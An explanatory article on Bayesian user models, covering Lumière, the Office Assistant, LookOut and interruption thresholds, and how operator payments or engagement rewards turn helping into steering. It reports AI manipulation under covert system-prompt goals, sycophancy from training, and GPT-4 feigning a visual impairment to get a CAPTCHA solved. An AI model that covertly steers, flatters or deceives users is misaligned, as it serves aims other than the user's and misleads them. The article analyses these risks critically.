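# Bayesian user models as a dual-use capability for helping or steering users

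## What a user model is and how it can serve two purposes

A user model is a program's running estimate of what a person wants, knows, is attending to and will probably do next. The program bases this estimate on recorded behaviour, such as keystrokes, pauses, menu choices or the wording of a question, and revises it as it records more. Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, counts recommender systems, tutoring programs, conversational agents and in-car services among the software that adapts to people in this way. A Bayesian user model expresses the estimate as probabilities and revises them with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Software that detects when someone is stuck can offer help at the right moment. The capability is dual-use because a seller or a campaigner could use the same knowledge to steer that person.

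Researchers at Microsoft began Lumière, an influential early project of this kind, in 1993. Their software estimated what help a person using the Excel spreadsheet needed from their mouse and keyboard activity. A much simplified descendant, the Office Assistant, shipped with Microsoft Office 97 in January 1997 (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013, *The Lumière Project*, first presented in 1998). *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that scanned the email a person had open and offered to schedule the meeting it mentioned. Today's assistants run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used such a model to turn screenshots of a person's computer into plain statements about that person, each with a confidence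 score.

LookOut is a mixed-initiative system, in which either the user or the program can take the next step in a task. The user could click an icon to open the scheduler, or the program could open the calendar unasked, ask the user first, or do nothing. A program that can act unasked has to estimate whether the user would welcome the action, so it needs some model of the user, unlike an ordinary menu command, which runs only when clicked.

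### How evidence changes the estimate

Suppose a program has to judge whether a spreadsheet user needs help. (All numbers here are illustrative.) The program starts from a prior, the probability it gives to a hypothesis before it has any evidence. Let the prior be 0.2, meaning that one user in five needs help at a typical moment.

Then the user stops typing. How much the pause should count depends on its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Say that people who need help pause with probability 0.6, and people who do not need help pause with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into a posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. With H for "needs help" and E for the evidence, the rule reads:

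p(H|E) = p(E|H) p(H) / [p(E|H) p(H) + p(E|¬H) p(¬H)]

p(help | pause) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

Next the user searches through several menus. Let people who need help do this with probability 0.5 and the rest with probability 0.1. The old posterior now serves as the prior:

p(help | pause, search) = (0.5 × 0.43) / (0.5 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 0.57) ≈ 0.79

Counting users gives the same answer. Of 1,000 users, 200 need help and 800 do not. Of the 200 who need help, 120 pause, and of the 800 who do not, 160 pause, so 120 of the 280 who pause need help. Of those 280, 76 also search the menu. Sixty of them need help and 16 do not, so 79 per cent of the users who both pause and search the menu need help.

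A pause counts as evidence only because people who need help pause more often than people who don't. If both groups paused equally often, the estimate would stay at 0.2. The second step also assumes that, within each group, a pause doesn't change the probability of a menu search. If contented users who had just paused browsed the menus with probability 0.3, instead of the 0.1 used in the calculation above, the search would raise the estimate only to about 0.56.

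Behaviour is hard to interpret, in large part because many explanations can fit the same action. The Lumière model allowed for the possibility that a user had paused because they were distracted by something unrelated to the task. Gena gives the example of a care robot that checks on an elderly person's medication and notices a slight hesitation. The person may believe they have already taken the pill, may have forgotten, or may be avoiding the subject. A robot that assigns a probability to each explanation has reason to ask a tactful question before it acts.

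### What is likely and what is worth doing

To choose an action, the program needs both the posterior of 0.79 and utilities, which are numbers that rate how good each possible outcome is. It calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

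The table shows how a help window that also carries an advertisement for a paid add-on scores by the user's values and by the operator's. The operator is the company or person that deploys the assistant and sets what it is rewarded for. The numbers are again illustrative, and doing nothing scores zero.

| Whose values | User needs help | User does not | Expected utility at 0.20 | At 0.43 | At 0.79 |
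|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's (minutes saved) | +4 | −6 | −4.0 | −1.7 | +1.9 |
| The operator's (cents earned) | +3 | +1 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.6 |

A program that acts on the user's values should stay quiet after the pause and open the window after the menu search. One that acts on the operator's values should open the window immediately, whatever the person is doing. If the operator can show only one advertisement an hour, it can use the estimate to pick a moment when the person is stuck.

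A Bayesian user model is dual-use because its estimate of what is likely is separate from the values that determine what is worth doing. Whoever controls the program can keep the estimate and replace the values. In Horvitz's notation, p(G|E) is the probability that the user has goal G given evidence E, and u(A,G) is the utility of taking action A when the user has that goal. Horvitz meant the utilities to be the user's, and LookOut let people enter their own, which changed how readily the program acted but not its estimate of their goals. The same calculation also works with utilities chosen by someone else.

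Writers on present-day systems make the same point without equations. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) argues that an assistant can better help someone with a tax return if it can infer whether they want advice, a completed form or a lesson. Street also warns that sensitivity to what people know and feel makes it possible to deceive them. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) accepts memory for a user's preferred tone or format, but objects when the same mechanism infers vulnerabilities to covertly optimize engagement. The assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built inferred from a wedding invitation on the screen that one of the researchers needed a suit, and it found a place to rent one within his budget. Knowing about the wedding and his budget would also be useful to a shop that paid for placement.

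A user model's estimates are harder to separate from the goals they serve in a system that runs for months than in theory. Someone has to decide which facts about a person the program will track, and a company that wants sales will track different ones from a company that wants finished spreadsheets. In particular, steering works better with a reaction model, the part of a user model that predicts how a person will respond to a given message. A reaction model still estimates what is likely, so it is consistent with the separation, but a designer of help software might never have built one. The goals can also affect the estimates over time. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots that adapt to their users, describes a loop in which the system's output changes what the person does, and the changed behaviour returns as data that confirms the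 original assumption. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the extreme case "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them.

### Helping, persuading, manipulating and steering

Helping means choosing actions for their value to the user, judged by the user's own goals. Persuading means trying to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls persuasion rational when it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and open goals, and leaves the person free to reflect. The study defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.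 Steering means choosing actions for their effect on a user's beliefs or behaviour, to serve an aim that is not the user's.

Persuasion and manipulation differ in how the influence works, while helping and steering differ in whom it serves, so either kind of influence can help or steer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a friend from going back to an abusive partner she has already resolved to leave. He manipulates her in service of her own goal. Steering, meanwhile, doesn't require false statements. In the experiment behind *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked comparably good stocks with an AI assigned to promote a particular recommendation. When the AI tied its case to a person's own circumstances, people moved further towards the recommendation, although the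 personal version contained no new evidence and they rated it no more correct or trustworthy.

Whether that AI manipulated anyone depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about that. On one influential view, manipulation is hidden influence. This would fit the stock experiment fairly well, since the participants' ratings barely reflected what had influenced them. But nagging and guilt trips are visible to their targets, and most people would call them manipulative. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery that leaves the target with a faulty belief or emotion, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes clear cases that each of these accounts misses, and some philosophers conclude that no definition will cover them all. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), discuss a politician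 who wins office with sound arguments for protecting the environment, a cause she does not care about. She seems to have used the voters even though they reasoned well.

Researchers who study AI disagree along similar lines. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, whereas *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) distinguishes manipulation by its covert optimization for an objective the user has not consented to. Andriella and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it mainly serves the system or its designer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still dispute how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice.

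Software complicates the question of whether manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a screen and keeps whichever ones raise sales or votes. It may well settle on a trick that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. If manipulation requires an intention, the algorithm did not manipulate anyone. One can drop that requirement, or follow Klenk in locating the wrong in a lack of care about whether the influence gives people good reasons. Steering, as defined above, avoids most of this dispute because it depends only on which aim the choice of action served. But the definition is hard to apply when a person's aims conflict. Street's example is a voter who wants the best candidate for the community but also prefers answers that leave existing political biases undisturbed, so an assistant that satisfies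 the second wish frustrates the first.

### Where an aim that is not the user's comes from

The clearest source is the operator's instructions, given in a system prompt that the model receives before the conversation and that users normally do not see. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments on public policy, finance and health in which the system prompt gave the model a covert goal of persuading participants to take one side. In one condition, the prompt also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, it gave only the goal, with a ban on misinformation and deception. Paid promotion is a more everyday example, and *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) points out that it looks more like manipulation when an assistant presents it as advice.

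Training can also give a model a foreign aim that nobody intended. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and the reward is only a proxy for the user's good. A common method rewards replies that human raters prefer. Street argues that this may reinforce sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they like to hear, because a model that can predict how a reply will make someone feel is well placed to please them at the expense of their longer-term goals. Engagement is a worse proxy. Andriella and colleagues observe that a system that maximizes engagement or acceptance is maximizing the outcomes through which manipulation operates, so the harm will appear as success in its own measurements. They class this as intentional when designers deliberately build in such a goal. An operator who rewards engagement because it is profitable therefore supplies a foreign aim through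 both instruction and training.

Finally, a model may have acquired a goal in training that neither the operator nor the reward specified. Street allows that deception could emerge by accident from a tendency within the model, and cites the case where OpenAI's GPT-4 told a person it had a visual impairment so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block programs. Human testers had set the task, so the case is better evidence of a model finding a deceptive means than of a model having its own goal. The three sources need different kinds of investigation. An auditor can read an operator's instructions, and can compare what a reward measures with how users fared. No document records an acquired goal, so investigators have to infer it from the model's behaviour or internal activations.

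## Inferring goals and needs from behaviour

The worked example in the previous section started from a pause and a menu search, but programs don't receive such facts directly. Excel in 1993 produced clicks, keystrokes and window changes, and someone had to turn these into evidence before applying Bayes' rule. Horvitz and colleagues describe how Lumière/Excel, their prototype for the spreadsheet, did this. They first showed the prototype to Microsoft's Office division in January 1994.

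### From clicks to recognisable actions

Ordinary Excel did not report what its users were doing, so the researchers worked with Excel's developers on a special version that did. It reported which menus a user visited, which dialog boxes opened and closed, and whether the user had selected a cell, row, chart or drawing. The researchers called these atomic events. This version still reported only some of what people did, so the team had to adapt its definitions of evidence to the events available.

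A single atomic event means little. Someone who opens the Format menu may know exactly what they want, while someone who opens five menus in ten seconds and chooses nothing probably does not. To pick out such patterns the team wrote the Lumière Events Language, a small language with operators for order and timing:

- Dwell(t): the user does nothing for at least t seconds.
- Seq(x₁, …, xₙ, t): the listed events occur in that order within time t.
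- TightSeq(x₁, …, xₙ, t): the listed events occur in that order within time t, and nothing else happens.

If a user deletes a chart and immediately presses undo, both Seq and TightSeq apply. If the user types some figures before pressing undo, only Seq applies.

Designers used these operators to define "modelled events", patterns such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". *Intelligent user assistance facility*, a patent application that Horvitz, Breese and colleagues filed in 1996, defines one called Dwell_on_Chart as selecting a chart and then doing nothing for five seconds. Because people work at different speeds, the language could also lengthen or shorten its time limits to match how quickly a person issued commands.

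The team chose which patterns to define partly by observing how human experts worked out what Excel users needed. Six classes of evidence came out of that work:

- Search: exploring several menus, scrolling through text, or clicking on parts of the screen that do nothing.
- Focus of attention: selecting an object or lingering on one part of a document.
- Introspection: a sudden pause after a period of activity, or a marked slowing down.
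- Undesired effects: undoing a command, or closing a dialog box soon after opening it without using it.
- Inefficient command sequences: doing in many steps what a shortcut would do in one.
- Domain-specific content: features of the document itself and of how the user handles them.

The first systems focused on the first five. Understanding a document's content would have required detailed common-sense knowledge, which the team avoided modelling at that stage.

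### What the network estimates

Lumière/Excel passed the modelled events to a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities given its causes. In one small network from the paper, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task influence whether the user needs help. A user who needs help is more likely to pause and to search the menus, but a distracted user is also more likely to pause. The program infers the probable causes from the behaviour it observes.

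A network can compare rival explanations, which the two-hypothesis calculation in the previous section could not. Suppose the program has good evidence that the user is on the phone, and that people on the phone stop typing with probability 0.9 whether or not they need help. The call then explains the pause, so the estimated probability that the user needs help stays at 0.2.

At regular intervals or when certain events occurred, the program calculated a probability distribution over about 40 problems an Excel user might have, such as trouble with fonts or charts. It also estimated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. A user may very probably be formatting a chart but not want help, or may be obviously stuck while the program has little idea why.

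The patent illustrates both estimates with a user who selects an entire spreadsheet and then pauses. The probability that this user needs help rises from 26 to 89 per cent. That passes a threshold the user has set, so a small window opens and offers help with formatting cells, checking spelling and performing calculations, all of which someone might want to do to a whole sheet. The program has calculated that the user very probably needs help, but it has not identified a single topic.

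Those percentages come from a demonstration, so they show how the model responded to evidence, not how often it was right. Experts had supplied the network's probabilities. Learning them from records of real use was still a research goal in 1998, and Horvitz and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the prototype.

### Old evidence and lasting knowledge

A menu search from a minute ago is weaker evidence of what a person wants now than one from two seconds ago. A thorough model would represent the user's goal at every moment and the probability of switching from each goal to another. The team studied such models, but these are slow to compute and require experts to estimate many probabilities. Lumière/Excel instead estimated only the current goal and made the likelihood of each observation depend on its age.

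Experts could set an observation's horizon, which is the time or number of user actions for which it keeps its full weight, and how its influence fades afterward. The influence could fade in a straight line or along a curve. For an exponential curve, the experts specified a half-life in user actions. In the patent's charting example, selecting a chart and pausing counts in full for 5 seconds and then fades until 15 seconds have passed, while a cancelled chart dialog counts in full for 20 seconds. The patent suggests a horizon of 60 seconds for most events.

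The evidence fades towards the value it would have had if the program had never observed the event. In the previous section's example, a fresh menu search favours "needs help" by a ratio of 5 (0.5 to 0.1), while the absence of a search has a ratio of about 0.56 (0.5 to 0.9). Suppose the ratio moves from 5 towards 0.56, covering half the remaining distance with each half-life, and the evidence from the pause stays fixed. The estimated probability that the user needs help starts at 0.79, drops to 0.68 after one half-life and 0.56 after two, and ends at about 0.29. This is lower than the 0.43 that the pause alone produced, because not searching the menus is a mild sign that the user is coping.

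A person's skills change much more slowly, so Lumière/Excel kept a competency profile in the Windows registry between sessions. Users could state their level of expertise. The program could also record which tasks that indicated skill they had completed and which help topics they had read, and use this to revise its estimate of their needs. In the patent's demonstration, the same series of actions leads to suggestions about fonts and advanced formatting for an expert, but basic work with rows and columns for a novice.

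The prototype also counted how often each problem had seemed likely during a session, and at the end it recommended reading on topics the user had not looked up. The patent describes a user profile, available over a local network or the internet, that could tailor the software wherever the user logged on.

### Adding the user's own words

People who asked Excel for help often used words that the program did not. A user might ask about a "graph" when the help index listed only "chart". *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1998) treats each word in a query as uncertain evidence about the user's problem. The prototype covered about 600 terms and 40 Excel problems. Usability specialists estimated how likely a user with a given problem was to use each term.

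To keep the work manageable, the method assumes that the user has one problem at a time. It ignores word order and unknown words, and it treats the known terms as independent of one another once the problem is fixed. The probability of a problem g given a query is then:

p(g | query) = α p(g) ∏ p(tⱼ | g) ∏ [1 − p(tₖ | g)] εˡ (1 − ε)ᵐ

Here p(g) is the prior probability of problem g. The first product covers terms in the query that the specialists linked to g, and the second covers linked terms missing from the query. The constant α makes the probabilities of all the problems add up to 1.

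ε is a "leak" probability, a small default for terms that nobody linked to the problem. The query contains l of these terms and lacks the other m. Without the leak, one unexpected word would reduce the probability of the correct topic to zero, however well the rest of the query fitted. The default also spared the specialists from estimating thousands of probabilities for pairs of words and problems with no obvious connection.

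Because the prototype ignored word order, it sometimes ranked topics on creating charts too highly for people who wanted to change an existing one. Someone who asks about "this chart" probably has a chart already, while someone who asks about "a chart" may want to make one. The researchers improved the results by using neighbouring words such as "this", "my" and "a" to estimate whether the object already existed. They also grouped expressions such as "delete", "erase" and "get rid of" so that the specialists could assess them together.

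Microsoft shipped a scaled-up version in Office 95 as the Answer Wizard. For Word alone, it covered more than 1,000 topics and 5,000 terms, with 145,000 links between them. Microsoft required a good answer among the top five suggestions for at least 99 per cent of a set of test queries. In studies with users, who could rephrase a question up to three times, about 75 per cent of queries produced such an answer. Heckerman and Horvitz attribute many of the failures to people who typed a single vague word instead of describing their goal as they would to a colleague. The 75 per cent result is still the best evidence here that this kind of inference worked for real users, but it covers only people who had asked for help and said something about what they wanted.

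Lumière/Excel combined a person's query with what it had already inferred from their actions. It calculated one probability distribution over problems from the actions and another from the words, then combined them by weighted multiplication. A problem ranked highest if both distributions gave it a high probability, or if one gave it a probability high enough to outweigh the other. If both distributions start from the same prior, multiplying them counts that prior twice, so the method only approximates Bayes' rule. In the patent's demonstration, a novice who has been adjusting rows and columns asks, "How do I make this look prettier?" The words alone could refer to almost anything on the screen, but when the program combines them with the recent actions, it ranks automatic formatting first.

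### When advice changes the evidence

Before building the models, the team tested whether people could do the job intended for the software. They used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine. Participants with varying skill in Excel worked through spreadsheet tasks. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would track their activity, occasionally guess how to assist them, and display its advice on a second monitor. In fact, experts in a soundproofed room were watching a copy of each participant's screen and typing the advice. The experts did not know what the tasks were. The researchers filmed both groups as they thought aloud.

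Experts with a full understanding of spreadsheets could work out what people were trying to do by watching their screens, but they found it hard. They were usually unsure of the person's goal and of whether a particular piece of help was worth offering. Sometimes the goal became clear only after a period of confusion. Their difficulty suggested that a program watching the same screens would often be uncertain too.

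Bad advice could mislead both the participants and the experts. Participants knew that the system was experimental, yet they usually read its suggestions carefully and often took them seriously. When an expert guessed wrong, the participant often dropped the task and tried the features that the advice described. The expert took this as proof that the guess had been right and sent more advice of the same kind. The study shows that this happened, but Horvitz and colleagues do not count how often.

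A program that uses Bayes' rule can make the same error as the experts if it ignores how its own recommendations affect the user's behaviour. As an illustration, suppose the probability that a user wants to make a chart is 0.3, and the user then opens the chart menu. Without a prompt, people who want a chart open that menu with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.05, so the posterior is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.035), or about 0.84. Now suppose the program has just recommended the chart menu. People who want a chart open it with probability 0.8, and others, out of curiosity or trust, with probability 0.5. The correct posterior is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35), or about 0.41. A program that ignores its recommendation will still calculate 0.84 and may recommend charts again as a result.

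The calculation goes wrong because the advice now also influences the user's behaviour, and the program leaves this out. Lumière's general diagram did include earlier help, but as an influence on the user's competence. That accounts for someone who no longer needs a help page after learning from it, but not for someone who opens a menu only because a window has just mentioned it. A designer could add the missing arrow from advice to behaviour, but would then need to know how people act when they receive advice they did not need.

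As the experts improved with practice, they offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps, and began it with conditions such as "if you are trying to do x". A conditional suggestion gives the user a reason to ignore a wrong guess, so the user's later behaviour is better evidence of their goals. A program with fixed probabilities would not learn this caution. One that learned from its own records could do worse, because its training data would include behaviour caused by its bad advice.

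Everyone in the study wanted to help, and the loop arose by accident. An operator who profits from a feature could start the loop deliberately by recommending the feature and then citing the resulting clicks as evidence of demand. Even without such an operator, a program rewarded for predicting people's goals could raise its score by suggesting goals that people readily adopt. Accurate predictions therefore do not show that a user model identified what someone already wanted.

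### What shipped as the Office Assistant

The Office Assistant, best known for its cartoon paperclip, left out much of this design. The table follows the comparison in Horvitz and colleagues' 1998 paper.

| | Lumière/Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of goals in each application, in less depth |
| Knowledge of the user | Lasting profile and estimates of competence | Neither |
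| Actions | Patterns of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Queries | Words combined with actions | Words analysed without recent actions or context |
| Unprompted help | When the probability that the user needed help passed a threshold | No use of the inference |

The Bayesian component worked only when a user asked for help. *More about learning from the past*, a Microsoft blog post by Steven Sinofsky, who led the design of Office 97, gives an example. If a user clicked Print, cancelled, clicked Print again and then clicked on the character, it would suggest help with printing. People could also type questions in ordinary language, and a question about sending Christmas cards to all their contacts led to the mail-merge feature.

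Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project*, his web page about the research, that the character's unprompted appearances came instead from "a relatively simple rule-based system" that the Office team added to bring it forward with tips. When the researchers heard of the plan, they worried that it would distract people. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997) reported that the periodic tips were essentially random. Horvitz told the magazine that the Assistant was "very much a first pass" and quite limited by the standards of research at the time.

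Users quoted by Salon called the characters "obnoxious", "pesky" and "too cutesy". One complained that she was already irritated by the time she pressed the Help button, and the capering figure felt like a slap in the face. Sinofsky replied that most of the feedback was very positive, but he conceded in a later post that the press and reviewers panned the Assistant almost universally. Most of these complaints were about the character's looks and manner, which had nothing to do with inference.

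The paperclip's reputation is therefore poor evidence about Bayesian user models. The public had not judged a program that remembered their skills, followed patterns in their actions and used a probability to decide when to speak, so the full design has neither failed nor succeeded in public. The account of the parts Microsoft removed comes largely from the people who designed them, and their own study had already found that even a human expert's well-meant wrong guess could mislead users.

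## Deciding whether and when to interrupt

The Office Assistant offered unprompted tips without estimating whether the user wanted them. Horvitz set out a rule for deciding whether to act in his 1999 paper on LookOut, a program that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in email. The rule starts from the probability that the user has a particular goal, then compares the expected utility of acting with that of doing nothing.

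### Four outcomes and a threshold

The user either has the goal (G) or does not (¬G), and the program either acts (A) or does not (¬A). Each of the four combinations has a utility between 0 and 1. The values here are illustrative.

| | User has the goal | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0.2 |
| Program does nothing | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.8 |

Giving help that the user wants scores highest. Failing to help a user who wants it scores 0.4, because the user can still do the job by hand. An unwanted window scores lowest because it covers the user's work and takes effort to dismiss.

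Let p be the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence. The two expected utilities are then:

eu(acting) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

eu(doing nothing) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Acting becomes more attractive as the probability of the goal rises. At the action threshold, p*, acting and doing nothing are equally good. To find p*, set the two expressions equal and collect the terms:

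p* [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants help. The bracket on the right is the harm of acting when the user does not. Solving for p* gives:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The program should offer help when the probability that the user needs it exceeds a threshold, p*, which is the harm of interrupting unnecessarily divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of helping when needed. In the table both are 0.6, so p* is 0.5. When the spreadsheet user stopped typing, the probability that they needed help was 3/7, or about 0.43. The program stays quiet because opening a help window has an expected utility of 0.54, compared with 0.63 for silence. After the menu search raises the probability to 0.79, the program opens the window.

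The utilities can change from minute to minute. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window does more harm when someone is deep in another task. If that lowered u(A,¬G) from 0.2 to 0, p* would rise to 0.57. A larger screen lowers the threshold, because the window covers less of the user's work. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without wanted help then does more harm. If u(¬A,G) fell from 0.4 to 0.1, p* would fall to 0.4.

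Designers or users can also choose a threshold directly, without specifying utilities, but their choice still implies some. Someone who sets p* at 0.9 is treating an unwanted interruption as nine times as bad as wanted help is good.

High stakes can justify acting on a low probability. Mutlu's university lecture slides, *AI as Design Material*, give the example of an Apple Watch that detects a fall and calls the emergency services after 60 seconds. Mutlu describes the watch's threshold as high, but by Horvitz's formula it should be low, because a needless call is embarrassing and a missed one may be fatal. If the benefit were 99 times the harm, the threshold p* would be 0.01. The watch can be this sensitive partly because it first prompts the wearer to confirm that they are all right.

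### Asking first

Horvitz adds a third option to the rule, asking the user, which is written D for dialog. A question usually bothers an uninterested user less than an unwanted action would, but it delays a user who wanted the program to act. Suppose u(D,G) is 0.85 and u(D,¬G) is 0.6.

The earlier formula gives two thresholds, one for each neighbouring pair of options. Asking instead of staying silent gains 0.45 if the user has the goal and loses 0.2 otherwise, so asking is better than silence above a probability of 0.2 / 0.65, or about 0.31. Acting instead of asking gains 0.15 if the user has the goal and loses 0.4 otherwise, so acting is better than asking above 0.4 / 0.55, or about 0.73. The program should therefore stay silent at a probability of 0.2, ask at 0.43 and act at 0.79.

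This works only if an unwanted question does little harm. If such a question scored only 0.3, asking would not be the best choice at any probability.

Mutlu teaches the three options as "act, ask, or wait" and illustrates them with Google Maps. The app reroutes a driver around a closed road without asking, asks before switching to a route that saves five minutes, and otherwise just displays the traffic.

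### How LookOut chose its moment

For each email the user opened, LookOut used a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their wording, to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz and his team first trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the user's calendar and half not. Lumière used a Bayesian network instead, but the decision rule works with a probability from any source.

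If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the email for a date and time and filled in an appointment. It interpreted "tomorrow" relative to the day the sender wrote the message. When it couldn't find a specific time, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month. This made wrong guesses less disruptive, since the user still ended up near the right page, so the threshold for acting could be lower.

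In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked its question aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". It waited longer for an answer when the estimated probability was high or when the user said "hmmm". If the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Cautious users could choose a manual mode, in which a red check mark showed when LookOut would have acted, so they could see how good its guesses were before letting it act on its own.

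Even when LookOut guessed correctly, it could interrupt users too early, while they were still reading. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the scheduler themselves. This time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve that levelled off. For the one user whose data he plots, the delays were all within about ten seconds. LookOut used a default curve from these studies to decide how long to wait, and could also fit a new curve to each user.

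The timing data came from occasions when users had started the scheduler on their own. This avoided the problem in the Lumière study, where experts took people's response to advice as proof that the advice was right. The classifier's later training was less protected from this problem, because LookOut labelled a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon afterwards, and Horvitz does not say whether he excluded the times when LookOut had suggested doing so.

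Horvitz gives no figures for how often LookOut interrupted people needlessly, and according to Mutlu it never became a product. LookOut shows that a program could apply the rule, but not how much users gained from it.

### Paying the program to interrupt

Suppose that the help window again carries an advertisement, and that the operator earns 0.3, on the same scale, each time the window opens. The operator adds this payment to both outcomes in which the program acts, so u(A,G) becomes 1.3 and u(A,¬G) becomes 0.5. The new threshold is:

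p* = (0.8 − 0.5) / [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1.3 − 0.4)] = 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25

After the pause, the program's probability estimate for what the user needs is still 0.43, but the program now scores opening the window at 0.84 and silence at 0.63, so it interrupts. By the user's own values, interrupting is still worth 0.54 and silence 0.63, so the user loses about 0.09 on average.

| Probability that the user needs help | Unpaid program (p* = 0.5) | Paid program (p* = 0.25) | User's expected gain from the window |
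|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Silent | Silent | −0.36 |
| 0.43 | Silent | Opens the window | −0.09 |
| 0.79 | Opens the window | Opens the window | +0.35 |

The two programs behave differently only when the probability that the user needs help is between 0.25 and 0.5. Someone who tested the paid version only on obvious cases would see it behave well, helping users who are plainly stuck and leaving contented ones alone. In the uncertain range, it opens the window despite an expected loss to the user, because the payment is larger than that loss. With a payment above 0.6, it would open the window even if the probability that the user needed help were zero.

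The payment also affects whether the program asks first. At a probability of 0.43, asking scores 0.71, which beats silence but not the paid window's 0.84. With these numbers, the paid program never asks, whatever the probability, because asking risks losing the operator's 0.3. If the question also carried an advertisement and earned the same 0.3, the program would ask even a user who certainly needed no help.

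### What an alert costs and what it is worth

The harm of an interruption depends on what the person is doing, though so far we have treated it as a fixed number. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) estimates this harm with a Bayesian network whose central variable is the user's focus of attention. The variable's states include concentrated writing, browsing documents, casual conversation, listening to a presentation and private time. The evidence includes the user's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, the program on the screen, mouse and keyboard activity, and sound in the office. A fuller version of the network also links each moment to the one before.

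The network gives a probability for each state of focus, F. Someone also has to assess what an alert would cost the user in each state. One method, which Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, describe, is to ask people how much they would pay to avoid it. The expected cost of alerting (ECA) is the average of these costs, weighted by probability:

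ECA = Σⱼ C(A, Fⱼ) p(Fⱼ|E)

Suppose an email arrives for someone who is probably writing. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Focus of attention | Probability | Cost of an alert | Contribution to ECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated writing | 0.6 | 50 cents | 30 cents |
| Browsing documents | 0.3 | 10 cents | 3 cents |
| Catching up on messages | 0.1 | 0 cents | 0 cents |

The ECA is 33 cents. Whether the alert is worth that much depends on how urgent the email is and how soon the person would have seen it anyway.

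Horvitz and his co-authors measure urgency as the value lost with each minute of delay. Suppose an email has a 0.2 probability of being urgent, in which case delay loses 4 cents a minute, and a 0.8 probability of being ordinary, in which case delay loses 0.25 cents a minute. Its expected criticality is then (0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 0.25) = 1 cent a minute.

The time between one unprompted look at the inbox and the next is the inspection interval. If this person last looked ten minutes ago and is equally likely to look every 30 or every 70 minutes, the email will wait another 20 or 60 minutes, or 40 on average. The expected value of transmitting an alert (EVTA) is the loss it prevents, here 40 minutes at 1 cent a minute. Subtracting the cost gives the net expected value of the alert (NEVA):

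NEVA = EVTA − ECA = 40 − 33 = +7 cents

The program should send the alert because NEVA is positive. If the person were going to check their mail in 20 minutes on average, NEVA would be −13 cents for the same email with the same urgency, and the program should not send the alert.

Several messages can share one interruption. Three emails worth 15 cents each would not justify separate alerts that cost 33 cents each. A combined alert might cost 38 cents, because it takes longer to read, but it would deliver 45 cents of value. Adding the values treats them as independent, but emails that arrive together often concern the same matter, so the total may be too high.

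Horvitz and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails to estimate urgency. Its clues included the sender's position in the organisation, whether the user was the only recipient, and phrases such as "as soon as possible". One author scored 200 emails from a three-day period by hand, and these scores correlated with the classifier's at 0.9. The match is strong, but the scores came from one person who had helped to build the system.

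The classifier ran in Priorities, an email program that many people at Microsoft tried. It sorted mail by urgency and could forward important messages to a pager. The full NEVA calculation ran only in a separate experimental version, and the paper does not report whether it left people better off.

### Waiting for a free moment

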